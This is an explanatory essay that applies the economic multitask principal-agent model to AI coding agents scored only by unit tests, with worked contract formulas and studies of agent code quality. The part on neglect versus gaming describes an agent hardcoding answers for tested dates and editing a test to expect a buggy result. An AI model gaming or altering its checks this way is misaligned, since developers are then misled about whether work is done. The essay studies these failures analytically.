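# Multitask Incentives and Narrow Graders: Do AI Agents Neglect What Is Not Scored?

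## What is the problem of paying for only part of a job?

Many jobs have several parts, and an employer can usually measure some of them better than others. If pay depends only on the parts that are easier to measure, the worker may give those parts more attention and the rest less. Economists call this the multitask problem.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) introduced this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* through a debate at the time over whether teachers' pay should depend on their pupils' test scores. Supporters argued that such pay would make teachers work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and pupils' spoken and written expression, because standardized exams test a narrow set of basic skills. They preferred a fixed wage to a bonus based only on test scores.

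Supporters and opponents of teacher incentive pay both assumed that teachers respond to money, but they disagreed about where the extra effort would come from. Supporters thought of effort as a single quantity that pay increases. Opponents thought of a working day divided among several duties, so that an extra hour of exam practice leaves an hour less for something else. Holmström and Milgrom built on the opponents' view. They argued that when a job has several parts, pay affects how workers divide their attention among those parts as well as how hard they work. In a factory, for example, paying per item may lead workers to make more items of worse quality, and if the firm secures quality in some other way, they may still abuse the machines they share. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage can be the employer's best choice even when one part of the job can be measured well. Whether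 real teachers behave as the opponents feared is an empirical question.

Training an AI agent can resemble this arrangement. The agent is typically a language model that acts over many steps, such as reading and editing files or running commands. It receives broad written instructions, but during training an automatic procedure scores only part of what it does. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. But an AI agent is not paid, and it is unclear whether it has anything like a worker's limited time to divide between tasks.

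### The parties and the terms

The principal is the party who wants the work done, such as an employer or the user or developer of an AI system. The agent is the party who does it. The principal usually sees the results but cannot directly watch how much work the agent puts in or which duties that work goes to. Economists call this hidden effort. For example, a school authority can read exam results but does not have an observer in every classroom.

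An incentive problem arises only when the parties' interests conflict and the principal cannot observe the agent's actions perfectly, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work for which Holmström shared that year's economics prize. If the agent always acted in both parties' interest, a fixed salary would be enough. If the principal could observe everything, the contract could deal with good and bad actions directly. With an AI agent, the conflict of interests looks doubtful, since we cannot assume that a model has interests of its own.

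The mandate is everything the principal has told the agent to do, including duties that nobody scores. The grader is the procedure that turns the agent's work into a score: an exam, a set of software tests, a checklist or another AI model. A measured criterion is an aspect of the work that changes the score, while an unmeasured duty is a part of the mandate that does not. In the school dispute, basic skills were the measured criterion and curiosity was an unmeasured duty. Incentive strength is how much the agent's pay, or the pressure of training, rises with the score, so a bonus of $50 per exam point is a stronger incentive than one of $5.

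The opponents' case for a fixed wage assumed that teachers teach without a bonus. Willing work is effort that the agent supplies, and directs as asked, without any reward for it. Holmström and Milgrom treat it as normal. In their account, a worker may enjoy the job up to some limit, and only work beyond that limit requires an incentive.

Neglect means giving less attention to an unmeasured duty because something else is rewarded. It differs from gaming, which is effort that raises the score but has no value to whoever is paying for the work. Holmström and Milgrom describe a case of gaming from 1989, in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. A teacher who dropped class discussion to drill those skills would be neglecting discussion, but the drilling would still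 have value.

### How a score changes a language model

A teacher responds to a bonus because she knows about it, whereas a score affects a language model through training, which adjusts numbers called parameters. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and its parameters determine how probable each possible next token is. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times and the grader scores each attempt. An algorithm then changes the parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. When automatic checkers supply the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is the setting of *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

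Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard recipe for coding agents. When the agent has finished, the grader runs a set of hidden tests on the final code. Each test returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the reward is the product of the results:

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

A single failed test therefore brings the whole reward to zero. *SWE-Master* (2026) has the same rule. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed did worse when Xu and colleagues tried it. Most tests in a typical project check that old features still work, and few check the requested change. Rewarding the fraction passed therefore creates a small multitask problem within the test suite, because an agent can get most of the reward by breaking nothing, which discourages it from making any changes.

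To see how the reward changes the model, suppose the model makes four attempts at one task and only the first passes all the tests. One method, which Xu and colleagues use, subtracts from each attempt's score the average score of the other three. The first attempt gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Training then makes the tokens of the first attempt more probable and those of the other three less so. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every difference is zero and the comparison doesn't change the model.

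The model does not have to read its score in this procedure. The tests stay hidden, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model, so the next version behaves a little differently. The reward can therefore change the model without appearing in anything it reads, unlike a teacher's bonus, which can change her teaching only if she hears about it.

### A coding agent with four duties

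In an invented example used from here on, a developer tells a coding agent to fix a bug, to leave the public interface unchanged (the functions that other people's programs call, and how they call them), to document the change, and to report honestly anything it could not do. The grader runs only the unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code's behaviour. The score is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

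| Duty in the mandate | What a failure looks like | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | The fault is still there | Drops to 0 if a test catches it |
| Leave the public interface unchanged | Other people's programs stop working | None, if no test uses that part of the interface |
| Document the change | The next programmer has to guess what happened | None |
| Report honestly what it could not do | The developer believes an unfinished job is finished | None |

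For the second row, we assume that the tests miss a change to the interface. In a real project, tests of old features would often catch such a change, and the duty would then be at least partly measured. In this example, the grader's score responds to one of the four duties, so coverage, the share of duties in the mandate that the score responds to, is 25%.

The unmeasured duties are ordinary ones, such as writing documentation. *Research Update* (2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, counted missing or incorrect documentation as a separate failure from faults in the code's core function. A submission counted as complete only if it had none of the listed failures.

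Suppose two attempts pass all the tests, but only one includes documentation. Both score 1 and get the same credit, so the scoring favors neither version. If the documented attempt scores above the average of the others, training makes its documentation tokens more probable along with everything else in it.

So an agent does not automatically neglect a duty because it is unscored. It would neglect the duty as the worker does only if doing it lowered the agent's score, which could sometimes happen. *SWE-Master* multiplies the reward by a factor α when an attempt runs out of time, steps or tokens. If α is below 1, an agent that overruns its limit while writing documentation gets a smaller reward than one that stops after the fix.

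### What the principal wants, what the mandate says, what the grader scores

These three layers can differ in two places. The first is between what the principal wants and the mandate. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example. An online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The user also needs the shop to charge each order exactly once, but doesn't mention it. The logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that builds exactly what the instruction describes will charge customers twice.

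To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real exchanges between developers and coding agents. The sessions averaged 17.11 user turns. Human annotators judged that in 56% of them, the opening instruction left out at least one requirement that later emerged as necessary. For those sessions, the annotators then reviewed the user's later messages, excluding uninformative ones such as "continue", and judged that the agent could have inferred 52.49% of the remaining requirements before the user stated them.

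The figures are rough. With 100 sessions, the 56% could be off by about ten percentage points either way from sampling error alone. The annotators also counted evidence that turned up partway through a session, such as error messages, so the 52% doesn't measure how much an agent could have worked out at the start. The developers may be unusual too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, but only from people who opted in to logging, whom it describes as early adopters.

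Some late requirements could also be changes of mind, which no opening instruction could have covered, but these probably explain only a small part of the result. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. Even if the true figure were 28% rather than 56%, incomplete instructions would still be common.

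Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each, and gave agents either the full list or a partial instruction of the kind a user might write. Eight leading models had first-submission success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. With the full list, they met 84% to 94% of the individual requirements, which is a fairly good sign for written mandates. But a program could check every requirement, and the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show what happens to a duty that is never scored.

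The second gap, between the mandate and the grader, is the one that matters for the multitask problem. It can remain even when the mandate is perfect. Adding "charge each order exactly once" to the instruction closes the first gap, but the second stays open if no test checks for double charges. Developers have a practical reason to accept this. A reward has to compress aims as different as correctness, efficiency, security and readability into one number, as *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) explains, and tests are readily available in software.

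What people want can differ greatly from what the tests score. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted). Some rejections were for style and project standards. Others were for code that broke something else or did not really fix the problem, so the tests were an imperfect measure even of whether the code worked.

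This is weak evidence about neglect. The maintainers applied standards that may never have appeared in the agents' instructions, which mixes the two gaps. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to review. And a model that writes poor documentation may never have written it well. A test for neglect needs a mandate that names the duty, a grader that does not score it, and a comparison of the agent's attention to that duty with and without the reward for everything else.

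Does rewarding the coding agent for passing the tests make it neglect the interface, the documentation and the honest report, as the multitask model would predict for a worker? If so, would a weaker incentive fix this, or would a grader that scores more of the job?

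## How does Holmström and Milgrom's model work?

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a principal chooses a pay rule and an agent responds by dividing effort among several tasks. The principal anticipates this response and chooses the rule that maximizes their combined payoff. The best rule depends on how well the principal can measure each task, whether effort on one task makes the others harder, and how much the agent would work without incentive pay.

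### The parts of the model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of n tasks, written as a vector t = (t₁, …, tₙ). For a teacher, t₁ might be the hours she spends on basic skills and t₂ the hours she spends on reasoning and curiosity. Her effort has a private cost C(t), which measures her tiredness and lost free time in money, and it brings the principal a benefit B(t). The cost is convex and the benefit is concave, so each extra hour is harder on her than the one before and worth a little less to the principal.

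The principal cannot see t. In the simplest version, the principal sees one signal for each task:

xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ

Here εᵢ is random noise that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. In an exam result, the noise might come from an unusually able class or an outbreak of flu. A matrix Σ lists the variance of each noise term and how the terms vary together. A large variance σᵢ² means a poor measure, and an infinite variance means the principal has no measure of the task. The principal may not observe the benefit either. For example, a school authority has no figure for everything its pupils gained from a year of lessons, so it cannot pay teachers a share of that gain.

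Pay is a straight-line function of the signals:

w = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β

Each α is an incentive strength, meaning the bonus for one more unit of a signal, and β is a salary. If every α is zero, the agent earns a fixed wage.

The agent dislikes risk, and the number r measures how much. Holmström and Milgrom chose an exponential utility function for her. With normal noise, this makes an uncertain income worth its average minus ½r times its variance. An agent with one task therefore values the job at:

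αt + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is the risk premium, which is how much less attractive the job is to her because her pay depends partly on luck in the measurement. Doubling the bonus rate doubles the swings in her pay caused by luck, which quadruples the premium.

The principal does not mind risk, and gets the benefit minus the average pay. If we add the two parties' gains together, the pay cancels out, because it only moves from one to the other. What remains is the joint surplus:

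B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

The expression αᵀΣα is the variance of pay when there are several tasks. The salary β does not appear in the joint surplus because it only divides that surplus between the principal and the agent. The principal can therefore choose the bonus rates that maximize the joint surplus, given that the agent will choose t in her own interest, and then set β so that she accepts the job.

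Holmström (2018) defends the straight-line rule in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, although many real contracts have targets and thresholds. He gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far below the target near the end of the month, or has already passed it, she does better to delay her remaining sales until the next month. Under a straight-line rule, one more sale always earns the same amount, so she has no reason to shift sales. Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that if an agent works continuously and can watch her results build up, the best rule under their assumptions is linear in the final total. They think the model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and they admit to stretching it further.

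### How the agent divides effort

The agent works on each task until a little more effort would cost her as much as it earns:

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i, or how fast her total cost rises as she does more of that task and leaves the others unchanged. If a task has no bonus, she still works on it until its marginal cost reaches zero, because beyond that point more work would be unpleasant.

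The marginal cost of one task can depend on effort on another. C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of task 2 rises with an extra unit of effort on task 1. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. For example, an evening of preparing drills may leave the teacher too tired to plan a discussion. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, perhaps because she comes across good material for the discussion while preparing the drills.

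Suppose the tasks are substitutes and the principal raises only α₁. The teacher does more drilling, which raises the marginal cost of discussion above its reward. She then cuts back on discussion until its marginal cost equals its reward again. This neglect doesn't require dishonesty or ill will.

The link between the tasks has to be in the agent's cost, C. Basic skills and curiosity might also each be worth more in a pupil who has the other, but that would be a link in the benefit, B. Holmström and Milgrom point out that the cross terms of C, but not those of B, enter the solution for the best pay.

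### The principal's best choice of pay

Because the agent sets αᵢ = Cᵢ, the principal can get a particular t only by setting each bonus rate equal to the matching marginal cost. One more unit of effort on task i then adds Bᵢ to the benefit and Cᵢ to the agent's cost. It also changes the risk premium, because the principal has to change the bonus rates to obtain it. At the best contract, these effects balance for every task:

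B′ = α + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα

B′ is the list of marginal benefits, and [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, which contains C₁₂ and the others like it. Solving for α gives the general solution:

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The solution holds when the agent puts some effort into every task.

If the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal has some measure of every task, the solution becomes α = B′, so each task earns its full marginal value. If the agent dislikes risk but the tasks and their noise terms are independent, the principal can treat each task separately:

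αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²)

The bonus is then smaller if the agent dislikes risk more, the measure is noisier, or Cᵢᵢ is larger. When Cᵢᵢ is large, the marginal cost of effort rises steeply, so the agent responds little to pay and the principal gets little effort in return for the risk.

When the tasks are substitutes, a poor measure of one task also lowers the best bonus on the other. As an illustrative calculation, take this cost function:

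C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more costly than the last. The term ½t₁t₂ makes the tasks substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½, and the last two terms make the first units of effort pleasant. In this example, a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the principal, and the measure of task 1 is exact. If the measure of task 2 is also exact, the best bonus is 1 on each task. If the measure of task 2 is noisy, with rσ₂² = 1, the best bonuses are 0.75 on task 1 and 0.5 on task 2. At rσ₂² = 9, they are 0.55 and 0.1. With no measure of task 2, they are 0.5 and 0, so the bonus on task 1 falls by half even though its measure is still exact.

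Holmström explains why a lower bonus on task 1 can help the principal. When the bonus equals the task's full value, the agent's last unit of effort on it adds no net value, so slightly less effort loses almost nothing. But the lower bonus makes the agent more willing to work on task 2. The principal can therefore encourage a task that is hard to measure either by paying for whatever poor measure exists or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it.

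### One measured task and one unmeasured task

If the principal has no measure of task 2, the second way is the only one left. This is the teacher's case as the opponents of incentive pay saw it, with basic skills as task 1 and higher-order thinking as task 2. The general solution then becomes:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the net value of one more unit of measured work. B₁ is the unit's direct value. To supply it, the agent gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of task 2. Since task 2 has no bonus, she keeps its marginal cost at zero. An extra unit of task 1 raises that marginal cost by C₁₂, so she cuts task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring it back to zero. Multiplying this reduction by B₂ gives the value lost.

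The denominator adjusts for risk. The expression in parentheses is how much the principal must raise the bonus to get one more unit of measured work, after the agent has readjusted her effort on task 2. If the agent is indifferent to risk or the measure of task 1 is exact, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to its numerator.

With the same illustrative cost function and no risk, the agent's two conditions are:

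t₁ + ½t₂ − 3 = α
½t₁ + t₂ − 3 = 0

Under a fixed wage α is zero, and she supplies two units of effort on each task. With a bonus, she supplies:

t₁ = 2 + 4α/3
t₂ = 2 − 2α/3

A larger bonus increases her total effort, as supporters of incentive pay for teachers expected, but reduces her effort on the unmeasured task, as opponents feared. Which side was right about the contract depends on what the two tasks are worth.

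| Illustrative case | Best bonus on task 1 | Effort under a fixed wage | Effort under the best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, each unit worth 1 | 0.5 | (2, 2) | (2.67, 1.67) |
| Substitutes, a unit of task 2 worth 2 | 0 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Complements (cross term −½t₁t₂), each unit worth 1 | 1.5 | (6, 6) | (8, 7) |

In the first case, the joint surplus is 10 under a fixed wage and 10.17 under the best bonus. A principal who forgot about task 2 would set the bonus at 1, the full value of measured work, and the surplus would fall back to 10. If both tasks were measurable, the surplus could reach 10.67, so the best bonus on task 1 alone achieves only a quarter of the possible gain over a fixed wage.

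In the second case, each extra unit of effort on task 1 reduces effort on task 2 by half a unit, which is worth exactly as much. The benefit therefore stays at 6 whatever the bonus, and a bonus only raises the agent's cost of effort. A fixed wage is the best contract available, with a surplus of 12. Effort of 2 on task 1 and 4 on task 2 would give a surplus of 14, but the principal has no way to reward the extra work on task 2.

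If a unit of task 2 were worth 3, the formula would give a bonus of −0.5, which is a fine for good results on the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom allow for this. But an agent who can freely lower her measured results would do so to avoid the fine, so the best bonus would then be zero, even though the task is useful and perfectly measured.

With complements, the correction raises the bonus. Each extra unit of measured work brings half a unit of unmeasured work, so the principal should pay 1.5 for a unit of measured work that is worth only 1 in itself. Risk shrinks the bonus but doesn't change its sign. With rσ₁² = 1, the best bonus falls from 0.5 to about 0.29 for the substitutes in the first row, and from 1.5 to about 0.86 for the complements.

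### Why a home contractor may get a fixed price

In the second row of the table, the fixed wage is best only because the values happen to cancel. Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1 gives conditions under which it is always best. They start by asking why contracts for home remodeling seldom reward finishing on time, as contracts for commercial construction often do, even though remodeling delays are common and can be very disruptive. They attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardized, which lets buyers specify and monitor its quality. A homeowner can check whether the work finished on time but has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

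Task 1 is again the measured task (finishing on time) and task 2 the unmeasured one (care). Holmström and Milgrom use the opposite labels in their original statement of this proposition.

The proof needs two conditions. First, the tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that the contractor's cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on his total effort and not on how he divides it. This cost is lowest at some positive total t̄. Second, care is essential, meaning that a job done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner, however promptly it is finished, so B(t₁, 0) = 0.

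Now compare the possible contracts:

1. **No bonus (α = 0).** The contractor works t̄ hours, because that is what suits him best. He doesn't mind how he divides them, so the homeowner can ask for the most valuable division. The benefit is positive and there is no risk premium.
2. **A bonus for finishing on time (α > 0).** Moving an hour from care to speed costs the contractor nothing and raises his pay, so he moves every hour. Care falls to zero and so does the benefit. His effort costs at least as much as before, and he may also bear risk. The joint surplus is lower than under the fixed wage.
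3. **A penalty for finishing on time (α < 0).** He puts no effort into speed and spends t̄ hours on care. The homeowner could have asked for that division under a fixed wage, without the risk, so the penalty cannot do better.

The fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, because the argument does not depend on r being positive.

Suppose the worker's cost is ½(T − 4)² and the benefit is √(t₁t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are his hours on the two tasks and T is their total. Under a fixed wage he works four hours, two on each task, and the joint surplus is 2. With a bonus of 0.1 per hour spent on speed, he works 4.1 hours and spends them all on speed, so the benefit is zero.

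It is hard to believe that such a small bonus would eliminate all care. This result comes from the assumption of perfect substitutes. If the contractor slightly preferred a mix of tasks, as the agent does in the earlier example, care would decline gradually, and a small bonus might be worth having. Holmström and Milgrom make a similar point in a footnote to a related result for employees, where a more general quadratic cost allows for some bonus. They also mention that the clauses may be missing from home contracts because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel any agreed deadline.

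### The assumption of willing work

The fixed wage works in Proposition 1 only because the contractor will do some useful work in return for it. The formulas represent this willingness with a marginal cost of effort that is negative up to t̄ and zero there. Holmström and Milgrom note that earlier single-task models typically assumed no work without incentive pay. That assumption did not affect the best contract in those models. With several tasks it matters, because a bonus on one task can eliminate the work the contractor would otherwise do willingly on an unmeasured task.

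The best bonus changes if the agent won't work willingly. Without the terms −3t₁ and −3t₂ in the illustrative cost function, the first hour of work is no longer pleasant, and an agent on a fixed wage does nothing. A bonus of α on task 1 gives t₁ = α and t₂ = 0. Even if a unit of task 2 is worth twice as much as a unit of task 1, the best bonus is now 1 instead of 0, because the principal has no unmeasured work to protect and may as well pay in full for the measured work.

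The home contractor's case is worse. If his cost is ½T², he does no work for a fixed wage, and any positive bonus produces speed without care. Since care is essential, no linear contract makes the job worth doing. If even the first unit of effort is unpleasant, the agent does nothing unless the bonus rate exceeds C′(0), the marginal cost of that unit. With a noisy measure, the risk premium is then at least ½r[C′(0)]²σ², however little work the principal wants.

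Some later models assume that agents will not work willingly. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026), which studies how well linear pay performs when the principal is unsure how effort turns into results, assumes that the cost of effort is zero at zero effort and strictly increases from there. An agent with such a cost would do nothing if paid a fixed wage, so Holmström and Milgrom's remedy could not work there.

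Proposition 1 also requires a willing agent to divide the work as the principal asks. The contractor is indifferent between speed and care, so Holmström and Milgrom assume that he follows the homeowner's wishes. If he spent all four hours on speed because he found it slightly more enjoyable, the homeowner would get nothing of value for the fixed wage. The agent in the earlier example with the quadratic cost is not indifferent. She supplies (2, 2) under a fixed wage because she likes that division best, and she would still supply it if the principal asked for (2, 4).

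The model also assumes that a bonus doesn't change the agent's cost function, so pay doesn't weaken the agent's enjoyment of the work. Erik Canton relaxed this assumption in a multitask model of public organizations where some employees care about the outcome for its own sake. He found that incentives strengthen that motivation under some conditions and weaken it under others, and that the best reward structure relied less on money. In *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation* (2021), employees value learning, and a bonus shifts their effort from learning to output without changing how much they value it. An agent can therefore neglect an unmeasured task while enjoying it as much as before.

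A principal whose agent won't work unpaid has another option, which is to let the agent keep the return on the unmeasured task. In Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 2, the unmeasured task is looking after an asset, such as a shop's equipment or the goodwill of its customers. An employee who doesn't own the asset should get a fixed wage, for much the same reason as the home contractor. An independent contractor who owns it already gains from looking after it, and needs a strong bonus on output to keep the two tasks in balance. Here the principal raises the weaker incentive instead of lowering the stronger one. (Propositions 3 to 7 deal with limits on private activities at work and with dividing tasks between workers.)

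Holmström and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as an example. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, whereas managers of company-owned stores typically received no explicit incentive pay. We would expect these contracts from Proposition 2, but they do not show how managers would have treated the stores if the chains had paid them on sales.

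### Which results need which assumptions

| Result | Must the tasks be substitutes? | Must the agent dislike risk? | Must the agent work willingly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single task with a noisy measure earns less than its full value | No | Yes | No |
| A measured task earns less because another task is unmeasured | Yes | No | Yes |
| The home contractor gets a fixed wage | Yes, perfect substitutes | No | Yes, and as directed |
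| A measured task earns more than its full value | No, complements | No | No |

The multitask problem can arise even when the agent is indifferent to risk, a point that Holmström and Milgrom credit to related work by George Baker. The standard remedy for such an agent is to sell her the whole business. She pays a fixed sum and keeps everything she produces, so she benefits from dividing her effort well. This works only if the benefit is something that she can own or that the parties can observe, and nobody can give a teacher ownership of the future value of her pupils' curiosity.

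Holmström and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage requires the tasks to be substitutes, so it fails when their costs are independent. Sato and Kamiya, in *A Multitask Model Without Any Externalities*, use a different model to derive a fixed wage for an agent with several tasks, even though the tasks are not linked in cost or production.

When tasks are complements, a bonus for the measured task also produces effort on the unmeasured one, so the agent doesn't have to be willing to work without a bonus. If the agent in the complements example no longer enjoys the first units of work, it does nothing under a fixed wage, but a bonus of 1.5 produces two units of task 1 and one of task 2. Most of the 1991 paper excludes complements. From Proposition 1 onward, Holmström and Milgrom treat effort as a single pool that the agent divides, which makes every pair of tasks substitutes, and they list this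 among the model's limitations. Anyone using the model to recommend weaker incentives therefore first has to show that the tasks compete for the agent's effort. In the illustrative case where each unit is worth 1, changing only the sign of the cross term raises the best bonus from half the value of the measured work to one and a half times its value.

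## Is neglecting a duty the same as gaming the grader?

Neglecting a duty differs from gaming the grader because neglect leaves useful work undone, while gaming adds useless work. A third failure is damage to the measurement, in which the agent changes the grader so that the principal learns less from later scores. These differences affect how strong the incentive should be. Gaming is a reason to weaken the incentive even if it takes no effort away from other duties, but an unmeasured duty is a reason to weaken it only if the reward for other work displaces that duty.

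### The three failures in the coding example

Suppose the bug in the coding example is that a function for counting the days between two dates ignores leap years. One unit test checks the number of days from 28 February to 1 March 2024. The right answer is 2, but the function returns 1.

An agent that neglects a duty corrects the leap-year rule but doesn't document the change, because training has rewarded it for concentrating on the tests. An agent that games the grader adds a line that returns 2 whenever the function receives those two dates. The test passes, but the function will be wrong again in 2028. An agent that damages the measurement edits the test so that it expects 1. The bug is still there, and the test will now fail for anyone who fixes it.

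| Failure | In the coding example | State of the bug | State of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | No documentation | Fixed | Still work |
| Gaming | Special code for the tested dates | Not fixed | Still work, but miss this bug |
| Damage to the measurement | An altered test | Not fixed | Now reject a correct fix |

The altered test raises the score only if the grader runs test files that the agent can edit. If the grader keeps its own hidden copies, the edit doesn't raise the training score, but the developer still ends up with a bad test. When the edit does raise the score, it is also gaming by the definition used here. It needs a separate name because the harm continues after the job ends.

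A developer would find the special code by trying the function on new dates, and the edit by comparing the test files with the originals. Neglect is harder to establish because the developer has to compare the agent's behavior with what it did without the reward.

Companies have had similar trouble. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of incentive theory, describes division managers at Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by timing shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm. Mechanics at Sears, whose pay depended on the profits from repairs, misled customers into authorizing unnecessary ones. Both are cases of gaming, and the Heinz managers also made their earnings a poorer guide to how their divisions were doing. (Gibbons uses "gaming" more broadly, for any distortion that a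 performance measure causes.)

### Distortion and noise

The classic single-task model can't represent these failures because it assumes that the principal can pay for output, defined as everything the principal cares about apart from wages. Gibbons admits that the model can't even express the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. A later model separates what is rewarded from what the principal wants. In *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, Gibbons and Kaplan credit this model to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) and describe it as in the spirit of Holmström and Milgrom (1991) and George Baker (1992).

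The agent chooses a list of actions, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Apart from random noise, their value to the principal is f·a and the score is g·a, where f lists the value of one unit of each action and g lists the effect of one unit of each action on the score. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so f·a = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ.

Two of Gibbons's examples show the difference between an unmeasured duty and an opportunity for gaming. In the first, the value is a₁ + a₂ but the score is only a₁, so the score leaves out a₂ even though it is useful. In the second, the value is a₁ and the score is a₁ + a₂, so the score rewards a₂ even though it is useless. In a third example, the value is a₁ and the score is a₂, so paying for the score achieves nothing.

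Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. A score is distorted if it rewards actions out of proportion to their value. It is risky if it varies for reasons outside the agent's control, as when a unit test sometimes fails because a server is slow. Averaging the results of many runs removes most of this noise but not the distortion, because the test still doesn't measure documentation.

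In Baker's 1992 model, distortion arises instead because the agent knows something about the circumstances that the principal doesn't. For example, a coding agent might see that one project has thorough tests and another has hardly any, and work harder on the first even if the second matters more. Holmström and Milgrom show that this fits into their model if we treat work in each circumstance as a separate task.

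A score matters for the actions it encourages, and even one that has closely tracked value in the past can encourage the wrong ones. Gibbons explains that a division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. Paying managers on earnings can still make them ignore the long-run work that the share price reflects.

### How much a distorted score can achieve

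To find the best incentive strength, suppose that the agent's cost is ½|a|², which is half the sum of the squares of its actions. The agent is indifferent to risk and receives b for each point of the score (b is the bonus rate, written α in the 1991 model). It maximizes:

b(g·a) − ½|a|²

The agent raises each action until its marginal cost, aᵢ, equals its reward, bgᵢ. It therefore chooses a = bg. The joint surplus, the value of the work minus its cost, is then:

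b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

This is largest when:

b = f·g / |g|²

At that rate, the surplus is ½(f·g)²/|g|². If the principal could choose the actions directly, the best choice would be a = f, which gives a surplus of ½|f|². Economists call this the first best. The share of it that the score can achieve is:

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. The score achieves the whole first best if the arrows point the same way and nothing if they are at right angles. The lengths of the arrows affect only the bonus rate. For example, doubling every entry in g halves the best b and leaves the surplus unchanged.

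Suppose, for illustration, that the coding agent's four duties are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1, 1, 1) and the first-best surplus is 2. The unit tests respond only to the bug fix, so g = (1, 0, 0, 0). The best b is then 1, and the surplus is 0.5, or 25% of the first-best.

| What the score responds to (illustrative) | Best b | Angle θ | Share of the first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug fix | 1 | 60° | 25% |
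| The bug fix and the interface, equally | 1 | 45° | 50% |
| The bug fix and the interface, weighted 3 to 1 | 0.4 | 51° | 40% |
| All four duties, equally | 1 | 0° | 100% |

The share of the first best achieved equals coverage when all duties are equally valuable and the score responds equally to each one it covers. Otherwise the two can differ widely. If a unit of the bug fix were worth 3 and a unit of each other duty 1, unit tests with 25% coverage would achieve 75% of the first best.

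Noise lowers the share further if the agent dislikes risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the surplus is then the first best multiplied by two factors:

cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

Here r measures the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. A noisy score that covers every duty is sometimes no better than an exact score that covers few of them. With rσ² = 12, a score that responds equally to all four duties achieves 4/(4 + 12), or 25%, the same as an exact score for the bug fix alone.

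The cosine formula also assumes that effort on one action doesn't make the others easier or harder. Budde gives an example with one useful action and one useless one, which the score rewards equally. The formula gives a share of 50%. But if the two are complements, so that doing one makes the other easier, the share rises to 75%, because some of the useless action is then worth doing to make the useful one easier. To know how badly a score distorts the work, the principal therefore needs to know what makes each action easier or harder for the agent, as well as what the score covers.

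### Adding a way to game the tests

Now suppose that the coding agent can also write special code for the tests. This is worth nothing, but each unit raises the score by twice as much as a unit of the bug fix. With this fifth action:

f = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0)
g = (1, 0, 0, 0, 2)

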